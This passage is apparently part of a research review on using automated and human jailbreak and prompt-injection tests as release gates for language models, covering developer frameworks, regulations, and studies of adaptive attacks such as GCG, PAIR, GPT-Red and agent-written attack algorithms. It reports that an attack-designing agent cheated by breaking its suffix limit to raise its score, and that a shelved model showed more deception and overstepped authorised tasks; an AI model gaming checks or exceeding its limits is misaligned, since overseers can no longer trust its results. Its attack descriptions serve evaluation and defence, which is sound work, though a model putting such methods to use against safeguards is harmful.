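The comparison also depends on running a new attack search on each version. If a developer instead replays the prompts that broke the old version, the new one can't do worse, because every prompt worked on the old version. The test therefore can't find any goals on which the new version got worse. Replays are useful for checking that an old problem hasn't come back after a fix.

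Replays can also make a small change look like a big improvement. Birur and colleagues attacked one OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, through two interfaces. Attack text made for the first interface worked on 28.0% of replays through the second, while a fresh search through the second succeeded 76.5% of the time. As far as the researchers could tell, both interfaces reached the same model. A new version or a rewritten system prompt could also stop stored prompts from working without making the model harder to attack.

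This kind of testing can be very cheap: the searches against all seven models in the study cost $32.27 in total. Those models return only a short answer, so testing a chat model that writes full replies would cost more, but a developer could still afford to test every candidate version. People trying jailbreaks by hand couldn't repeat thousands of attempts identically on each version, so an automated gate is better suited to the narrow job of detecting whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's refusals.

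### When developers train on the test

A gate's results become less informative once developers use them to fix the model. The quickest fix is to train the model to refuse the prompts that worked. The same prompts then fail, and the score improves. This may be why the GCG prompts published with JailbreakBench mostly stopped working on OpenAI's models.

Training against the whole attack is better, but it still tends to improve the score more than the model's general robustness. This happened when HarmBench trained a version of Mistral-7B against GCG. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models, which remained vulnerable to new techniques after several rounds of attacks and retraining.

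The simplest remedy is to hold out some goals that the people who train the model never see, and to report the success rate on them separately. If that rate is much higher than the rate on the familiar goals, the developer has probably fitted the model to the familiar ones. With 100 goals in each set and a 4% success rate on the familiar goals, the held-out rate would have to be about 12% before the gap was hard to attribute to chance. Once the developer has studied the failures on held-out goals and fixed them, those goals should be treated as training data and replaced. Goals from a public list may already be in the training data.

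Running a new search for each test avoids relying on prompts the developer has already patched, because the search looks for new ones that work on the current version. But a developer can also train the model against an algorithm's predictable features, such as the genetic AutoDAN's reliance on one hand-written starting prompt.

The gate should change some of its attacks from time to time and keep at least one out of the model's training. PAIR and GCG almost never succeeded against Llama-2 on JailbreakBench, but a third attack usually succeeded. Birur and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed attack templates. A direct command to choose the wrong answer worked on gpt-6-luna 1.2% of the time. Adding a false record that someone had already approved that answer raised this to 68.2%, so a gate that used only the direct command would have made the model look almost immune.

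When a developer changes an attack, the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The developer can fix this by also running the new attack on the old model version, if that version is still available.

### Checking for over-refusal

A model that refuses every request will pass any of these gates if the judge is accurate. The gate therefore also needs a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse. JailbreakBench has a convenient list of such requests. A limit of 20%, for example, would have stopped Llama-2 but not Vicuna, even though Llama-2 looked safer under attack.

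The developer can pair these results as well. In this invented example, each version faces 100 harmful goals under attack and 100 harmless requests:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 12 | 4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 8 | 31 |

Suppose the new version refuses 27 harmless requests that the old one answered and answers 4 that the old one refused. McNemar's test gives (27 − 4)² / (27 + 4), or 17.1, so the rise in refusals is very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether eight fewer jailbreaks justify the extra refusals depends on the product, but the new version would pass as a clear improvement under a gate with a single pass mark.

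Detectors like garak's are better suited to this test than to judging jailbreaks, because this test measures whether the model refused. But a model trained to give safe completions may reply politely to a harmless request with a partial answer that omits what the user needed, and a search for refusal phrases would count that as an answer.

Testing only harmless requests that resemble harmful ones overstates how often the product refuses ordinary users, so the developer should also test a sample of everyday requests. That test has to run with the product's filters on, because some filters, such as perplexity filters, can block harmless requests that the model would have answered.

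## What developers, standards and governments document about release testing

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish pass-or-fail release tests based on GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR. They test for jailbreaks mostly with their own attacks, and people weigh the results together with other evidence. Only xAI seems to have published a numerical limit on answers to dangerous questions, and it removed the number in June 2026. China has a numerical pass mark, but it applies to plain questions without jailbreaks.

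Developers publish two kinds of document about release testing. A system card, or model card, reports the tests of one model. A safety framework sets out in advance how the company will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a framework, including all five covered here.

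| Developer | Jailbreak tests described | Static or adaptive | Published pass mark | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Red teaming of the model and its safeguards | Adaptive | None | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Stored prompts from attacker models, and live attackers | Both | None | Company leadership, which the board can overrule |
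| Google DeepMind | Automated safety tests and red teaming | Adaptive for prompt injection, otherwise unclear | None | An internal governance body |
| Meta | Red teaming for catastrophic misuse | Unclear | None | Meta's own reviewers |
| xAI | Known and in-house jailbreaks, StrongREJECT, long conversations | Probably both | Under 5% until June 2026, none since | Not specified |

For every developer except xAI, the last column relies on a framework from 2025, and companies revise these often.

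### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed account of jailbreak testing. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of these prompts that each model refuses, with 95% confidence intervals. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

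As with any replay of stored prompts, comparisons on the fixed set favour the newer model, because the attackers targeted the older ones. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores. To guard against training on the test, OpenAI takes half of the prompts from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data.

In a second test, the attackers adapt their strategy to the target's answers over several turns. This is closer to PAIR, although PAIR starts a new conversation with every prompt. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the score is one minus the best-of-n ASR. OpenAI plots this score against the attacker's budget, which is much more informative than a single percentage. It doesn't name a score at which it would hold the model back.

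OpenAI runs both tests on the model without its production classifiers, which would make the finished product harder to jailbreak. The results therefore cover only one layer of protection and can't be compared with tests of a whole product.

Earlier OpenAI system cards reported a score labelled StrongREJECT, but it differs from the original rubric of that name, which Souly and colleagues designed to measure how useful a reply is to an attacker. For GPT-5, OpenAI inserted forbidden requests into known jailbreaks and had its own graders check whether the replies broke its policies. The score is the share of replies that were not unsafe, so higher is better. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, so about 12% of the replies were unsafe. OpenAI still released the model, and on its page of evaluation results it describes such scores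 as one part of its safety decisions.

### xAI's vanished ceiling

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and publishes its model cards as SpaceXAI. In the framework it updated in December 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. The queries came from an internal benchmark that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

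The rule predates the December version, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already objected that xAI didn't specify whether the ceiling applied with or without jailbreaks. The December version didn't specify this either. A model that answered 4% of the queries without jailbreaks and 50% with them would pass if the ceiling applied only without jailbreaks, and fail badly if it applied with them. xAI also didn't say how many queries it would test or how many times it would try each one.

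The company's model cards do separate plain requests from jailbreaks. These are the shares of harmful chat requests that two generations of Grok answered, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026):

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak in the user's message | Jailbreak in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 7% | 2% | 2% |
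| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, one agent | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Grok 4.1's 7% is above the ceiling but not necessarily a breach of it, because these requests cover xAI's whole safety policy and the ceiling covered only biology and chemistry. Surprisingly, Grok 4.1 gave fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests, as did some systems in the MLCommons benchmark. The model may have recognised the jailbreaks. If so, they were probably well known or easy to spot, and a low rate of harmful answers to them is weak evidence of how the model would respond to new ones.

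Low compliance rates in chat also don't carry over to agents. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several steps and tools.

xAI (2026) removed the ceiling in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. The company now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after allowing a margin of safety. It still requires evaluations before public release, but makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence together. The framework mentions "risk owners" who are responsible for particular risks, but doesn't specify who can stop a release.

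SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, nevertheless reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" on knowledge that could help with biological or chemical weapons. The June framework contains no numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't check this claim. These are thresholds for dangerous knowledge in any case. For jailbreaks, the card gives the share of attacks that got forbidden help:

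| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long conversations | not reported | 1.0% |

The newer model looks much safer on one test, but its failure rate more than doubled on another. SpaceXAI doesn't explain the increase or give the number of prompts, so the increase could be due to chance. Because the company released the model, any maximum failure rate it sets internally for StrongREJECT must be above 3.9%, unless someone waived the limit. The company also updates its standard attacks continuously, which keeps the test relevant but means that rates from different cards aren't directly comparable.

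SpaceXAI ran these tests with its production safeguards on, while OpenAI ran its tests with production safeguards off. Grok's 3.9% and GPT-5.2's 12% are therefore not comparable, even though both companies call the test StrongREJECT.

A model can be cheap to jailbreak even if its developer's own attacks rarely succeed. The standard attacks in SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time, but FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of developing an attack that worked on the model in every tested domain at $58.

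Grok 4.7 followed in September 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model set records for blocking malicious requests on two benchmarks. One of them, HackerBench, is SpaceXAI's own. Beating other models on it doesn't show that the failure rate is low enough for release.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

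Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, requires jailbreak resistance once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that reaches it needs stricter protections, called ASL-3, and Anthropic must show through red teaming that these hold up against persistent attempts at misuse.

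A jailbreak test can therefore stop a release at Anthropic, but the conditions are very different from those of the gate in the previous section. The test applies to a narrow class of catastrophic requests and covers the whole system, including classifiers and monitoring. The company has to make a convincing case to its own decision-makers, and no percentage decides the outcome. A model that is easy to jailbreak into writing insults could pass. A model that GCG can jailbreak when it runs without safeguards could also pass, provided that the classifiers catch the resulting outputs.

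This approach makes sense if the main concern is mass harm, since an ASR over 100 mixed goals counts a rude poem and a weapon recipe equally. In a post about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity. Severity ratings could address the same weakness in the ASR, but they would introduce disagreements about how to rate each case.

A change in a developer's policy can change what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 is allowed to help find vulnerabilities in source code. A judge that still applies the older policy would record these permitted answers as successful attacks, making the new version look less robust than it is.

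Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection, tests whether a model has reached them, and prepares mitigations. The company publishes no maximum attack success rate.

Google DeepMind's model cards are also hard to check against a pass mark. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated safety test results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. A fall of two points could be from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%. These changes are enough to detect a regression, but they don't show how often the model fails.

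Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that continuously attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, focusing on instructions hidden in material the model reads. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 comes closest to naming one of the three algorithms. It lists TAP, the successor to PAIR, among its automated attacks, but for testing prompt injection and without a pass mark.

Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta assesses whether a model would make possible a catastrophic outcome that would otherwise be out of reach. Meta commits to holding back any model it rates as high risk until mitigations have reduced the risk. Resistance to jailbreaks can affect that rating, but the framework doesn't specify an attack or a success rate.

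### What outsiders can't check

Developers leave out most of the quantities that determine an ASR, so readers can't reproduce these results. They rarely publish the number of goals, the attacker's computing budget or the judge's error rates on the model tested. Most importantly, they don't publish what result would have led them to delay the release.

Keeping the attack prompts secret is reasonable, since published prompts soon lose their value as a test and others could use them to do harm. Leaving out the judge's false negative rate is a more serious omission, because publishing it would help attackers very little and SpaceXAI's 0.04% is hard to interpret without it. A figure of 0.04% requires more than 2,000 graded attacks, but reading a few hundred of the replies marked safe would show whether the judge misses many harmful ones. SpaceXAI doesn't report such a check.

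These documents don't mention GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR, but developers may still run them internally. OpenAI writes only of attackers "such as" GPT-Red, and SpaceXAI includes "published" techniques in its standard set without listing them. But the public can't identify a released frontier model that passed a specified GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR test at a specified rate.

### Releases that tests stopped or changed

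In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are faults in what the model does on its own initiative, and nothing in the reporting suggests that a high jailbreak rate played a part.

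The case is good evidence that a large developer will hold back a flagship model because of safety tests, at considerable commercial cost. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced formal alignment evaluations that could block even internal use. It didn't publish a pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders don't know how far the model fell short.

On October 26, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the GPT-6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra, so it did not stop the whole series. The addendum has sections on jailbreaks, respecting warnings and avoiding deception. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17.

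OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release in response to an outside test. SecureBio got access on October 26 and tested several configurations of the same underlying model (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). On a benchmark of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in a similar test. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6. The updated variant refused every request.

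Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because every variant refused when the full production safeguards were on. A test of just the model, without those safeguards, would have revealed it but overstated the danger to the public. OpenAI knew which task had exposed the fault when it made the quick fix, so refusals of every request on that task are weaker evidence that the fix works than refusals on a new task would be.

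The clearest case of a jailbreak taking a model out of use came after its release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the US government later ordered restrictions on access because of a narrow jailbreak concern, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users while it complied. A well-known jailbreaker had also claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic has since restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

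VPNCentral is a minor outlet, so the details of the order need better confirmation, but Anthropic's announcement of the redeployment supports the basic account. If the account is right, a single jailbreak had more effect than any published success rate, even though it would barely have changed an average over hundreds of goals.

### Law, voluntary standards and proposals

The public rules differ in whether anyone has to follow them as well as in what they require.

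| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Numerical pass mark | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI security standard | Voluntary in form, but regulators use it when they approve services | Tests on banks of questions | Refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of acceptable ones | The regulator |
| EU AI Act | Law | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | None | The European Commission |
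| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Safeguards that withstand jailbreaking | None; developers set their own criteria | The developer |
| California's frontier AI law | Law | A published safety framework | None | Nobody |
| Three US federal proposals | Not law | Government-organised evaluations | None reported | A new federal regulator |

China comes closest to a release gate with a fixed pass mark. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, providers must build a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, covering forbidden political content as well as harms such as discrimination. The tester draws at least 300 of them at random, and the model has to refuse at least 95%. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. China turned the document into a national standard,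 GB/T 45654, in 2025.

The second requirement guards against over-refusal, and Llama-2 would probably fail it. A 300-question test is large enough to be useful, because a model with a true refusal rate of 93% on forbidden questions would pass only about 10% of the time.

A model's refusal rate on plain questions is weak evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks. Llama-2 refused nearly every plain harmful request on a single try, but one of the attacks on JailbreakBench usually succeeded against it. Under the standard, providers also build their own question banks, so they can fit the model to the test.

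The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those trained with the most computing power, to conduct and document adversarial testing. It sets no pass mark and doesn't specify which attacks to use. Testing must reflect the state of the art, so running GCG once would hardly satisfy the Act if better methods were available. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that doesn't comply.

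Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice agree to define measurable risk tiers, decide in advance what would be acceptable, and make safeguards robust to attacks such as jailbreaking. The tiers have to refer to a model's capabilities, so a company can comply without setting a maximum attack success rate. xAI's June 2026 framework, for example, takes its list of risks and much of its vocabulary from the code, but it is less specific about refusals than the framework it replaced.

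California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with the act. A developer can still meet the publication requirement if it replaces a numerical limit in its framework with the word "acceptable".

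*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of December 4: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under any of these bills, the regulator would still have to decide which attacks count and how many must succeed before it blocks a model.

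## Tests against attackers who adapt, and against people

A model with a low score under GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR may be hard to jailbreak in general, or may only resist these three attacks. Researchers have tested this by using stronger attackers against models and defences with low published scores. In most of these experiments the success rate rose substantially, often from near zero to above 90%.

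### Static, generic and adaptive attacks

A static attack replays stored prompts. A generic automated attack, such as a standard run of GCG or PAIR, searches for new prompts but follows the same procedure whatever defence it faces. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes the method until the attack succeeds. For example, Boreiko and colleagues made GCG adaptive by restricting it to tokens that a perplexity filter would accept. A release gate that runs a new standard search on each model version is therefore still using a generic attack.

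Stored attack prompts can work less well than plain requests. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) tested AI agents, which combine a model with software that lets it use tools. Transferred GCG suffixes and AutoDAN prompts often had lower success rates than the plain requests, probably because they looked more suspicious. A tester who ran only these prompts would underestimate how often the agent complies with a plain request.

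### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published the broadest adaptive test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the 12 defences add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on example attacks, and four use a classifier to detect attacks. The other two run a hidden check that an injected instruction should disrupt. The researchers tested only two of the defences against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection.

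Every attack worked in a loop of writing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and using those to write more. There were four types of attacker:

- **Gradient:** standard GCG, which the team used against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a model without safety training wrote prompts in 32 sessions of five rounds each, and the training made prompts like the high-scoring ones more probable.
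- **Search:** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising prompts from an evolving population, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People:** over 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement-learning attack resembles PAIR, except that the attacker's weights changed as it learned and the researchers gave it the part of each paper that explains how the defence works.

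A benchmark's stored attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time. When the same model also used Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, the stored attacks succeeded in 1% of scenarios and the search attack in 99%. The 1% rate is probably low mostly because of MetaSecAlign's own training, since the stored attacks succeeded in 28% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting.

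Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the stored attack in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 75% of them. A gate that only replayed the stored attack would have given this model a perfect score.

In the jailbreak tests, reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench goals against Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, reinforcement learning reached 98% and GCG 96%. But Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. GCG's uneven results elsewhere are consistent with their judgement.

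The study has several limits, most of which the researchers state. They tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. Some attackers had information that an outsider would lack, such as a classifier's confidence score. Against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

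The study also left out defences in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would certainly fail in most of the study's scenarios. So the results don't show that every defence against prompt injection fails. Such planning wouldn't help against jailbreaks, though, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and the agent bases its plan on the user's request.

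### People against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR

In an earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared people with the three algorithms on the same goals. They hired experienced testers to attempt 240 HarmBench goals through a chat interface. Up to three testers could try each goal, with 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it successful. The team also ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings.

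The targets were versions of Llama-3-8B with different defences. LAT trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

| Attack | Circuit Breakers | LAT | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
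| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The high automated scores were informative, since DeRTa was also the easiest for people to jailbreak, but the low scores weren't. The automated attacks succeeded on 20 goals against Circuit Breakers and 24 against LAT, yet people jailbroke LAT on 57 more goals than Circuit Breakers. A release gate with a 10% pass mark would have passed both, even if it had combined all six automated attacks.

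The human testers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed in a single turn. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, so the extra turns probably explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't one-to-one, because people also cost far more and the limits on time and computing power aren't equivalent. Still, users of a chat service can hold conversations too, so a release gate with only single-turn attacks leaves out an ordinary way of using the product.

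The testers described adapting to each defence. One found that a favourite tactic from an earlier target hardly worked on LAT, and switched to another that worked. Several complained that the defended models refused harmless questions, and one said that as a user they would have looked for a different product.

Automated attacks can also find such weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to reach a 100% success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, compared with 5.4% for PAIR and 51.7% for people in the earlier study. The two studies may differ in their goals and in the exact version of the defence, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The algorithms probably did badly in 2024 because they were generic rather than because they were automated.

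### Comparisons that automation won

Nasr and colleagues also compared people with their search attack on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people took part, and the search ran only once per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people succeeded in fewer than the search did.

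In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the attempts. They labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure, and persistent users were more likely to count as automated. People who can write attack software may also be more skilled attackers. The result is decent evidence that serious users benefit from automation, but the 22-point gap probably overstates the benefit.

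Dheekonda and colleagues cite a related benchmark of 70 challenges on which frontier models working alone solved up to 61%.

OpenAI reported a much larger advantage for automation in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model trained against many defending models at once. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. In prompt-injection scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time and human attackers 13%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The target, GPT-5.1, was probably among the earlier OpenAI models used to train GPT-Red, so only the scenarios were clearly new to GPT-Red.

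The human score also depends heavily on how each study counts successes:

| Study | What counts as a human success | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any of up to three testers succeeds on a goal | 52% to 88% | 8% to 68% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Any participant succeeds in a scenario | 100% | 69% |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user solves one puzzle | 47.6% | 69.5% |
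| Wallace and colleagues | Apparently, the average attack written by a person succeeds | 13% | 84% |

Human attackers score highest when one success by anyone in a large group is enough, and lowest when the score is an average over all their attacks. The 13% is therefore a poor guide to what a group of experts could do. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may still find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't produce.

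In another of their experiments, an attacker that refined its attack step by step did better than one that made independent attempts with the same number of queries. The original PAIR experiments had favoured many short streams. The new experiment tested whether a model would break its developer's instructions, not whether it would give harmful help. But attacker models have also improved a great deal since 2023, so running PAIR with an old attacker model and three rounds may miss much of what refinement can now achieve.

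OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, the new model resisted all of them, although the judge misgraded one reply as a failure. That static test alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on prompt-injection tests kept out of training, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks.

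When GPT-Red searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. That is a big improvement on earlier models, but GPT-5.6 had been trained against this same attacker.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks used to need an expert to redesign the method for each defence. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Claudini*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of 33 existing attacks related to GCG. It then repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the result to plan the next one.

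One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one dangerous request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new algorithm got the classifier to pass 80% of these requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. A second, independent run reached 75%.

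Those figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best of about 100 versions from each run by its success on the same 40 requests. But they had also picked the best existing algorithm from a long list, and selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 requests. To complete a jailbreak, an attacker who gets past the filter still has to get the model behind it to answer.

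The agent's methods also worked on a defence they weren't designed for. The agent developed another set of methods on three small models, where the task was to force the models to output random tokens. The best of these methods had a 100% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning old ideas. The agent did far worse when it started with only GCG and internet access. It also cheated late in one run, for instance by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random seeds. This improved its training score but not its results on new requests, so anyone using such an agent needs held-out goals and a person to check its work.

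*Claudini* proposes that any defence claimed to be robust should at least survive this kind of search. That is a sensible standard for developers, who have the weights the method requires. Failing the test shows that a defence has a real weakness. These algorithms only optimise short strings of tokens, though, so a defence that survives them could still be broken through conversation.

Agents can also design attacks without access to the weights. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses a coding agent to rewrite the program that produces jailbreak prompts. In the later rounds of a test on GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. An algorithm like PAIR improves its prompts but not its own procedure, so it can't make the changes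 that helped most in this test.

Gautam and colleagues also used the method to build two sets of 200 prompts, which are now stored prompts like any others. On models the agent hadn't attacked while building it, one set succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best existing set.

*AgenticRed* (2026) reports that attack systems designed against a small open model succeeded on all the HarmBench goals against GPT-5.1 without further changes. A human check confirmed about nine in ten of the successes the judge counted, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, but it is far stronger than the model the attack systems were designed against.

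### The typical attacker and the worst one

These experiments assume a capable and persistent attacker, as is standard in computer security. A developer could reply that most people who try a jailbreak are neither. If a defence makes jailbreaks slower or more expensive, many of them will give up, even if an expert could still succeed.

Good evidence supports the first part of this reply. In Mulla and colleagues' data, 41.1% of users never solved a puzzle, the median user made only 18 attempts, and only about 5% automated any of their work. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters help block unsophisticated attacks.

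Competition results suggest how much a more resistant model could help. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. Every model failed at least sometimes, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, persistence would have these effects:

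| Attempts | Success at 0.5% per attempt | Success at 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9% | 80% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Most people who try 18 times would fail against the more resistant model, but almost everyone who tries 1,000 times would succeed. Real attackers vary in skill, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could also see the agent's conversation before attacking, which real attackers usually can't. But successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

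The organisers have repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar competition in spring 2025, in which Claude models were also the most resistant. Differences in how well models resist human attackers may therefore be fairly stable.

Added defences raise the cost much less than the reply assumes. Nasr and colleagues recorded how many queries their search needed before its first success, and how often the protected agent could still do its ordinary work. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

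| Defence | Search succeeded | Median queries per success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. The medians leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the extra effort an attacker needs. But a few dozen queries would do little to deter an attacker who uses a script. Choosing a more resistant model worked better. GPT-5 Mini without any defence limited the search to a 75% success rate, with a median of 58 queries, and still completed 72% of ordinary tasks.

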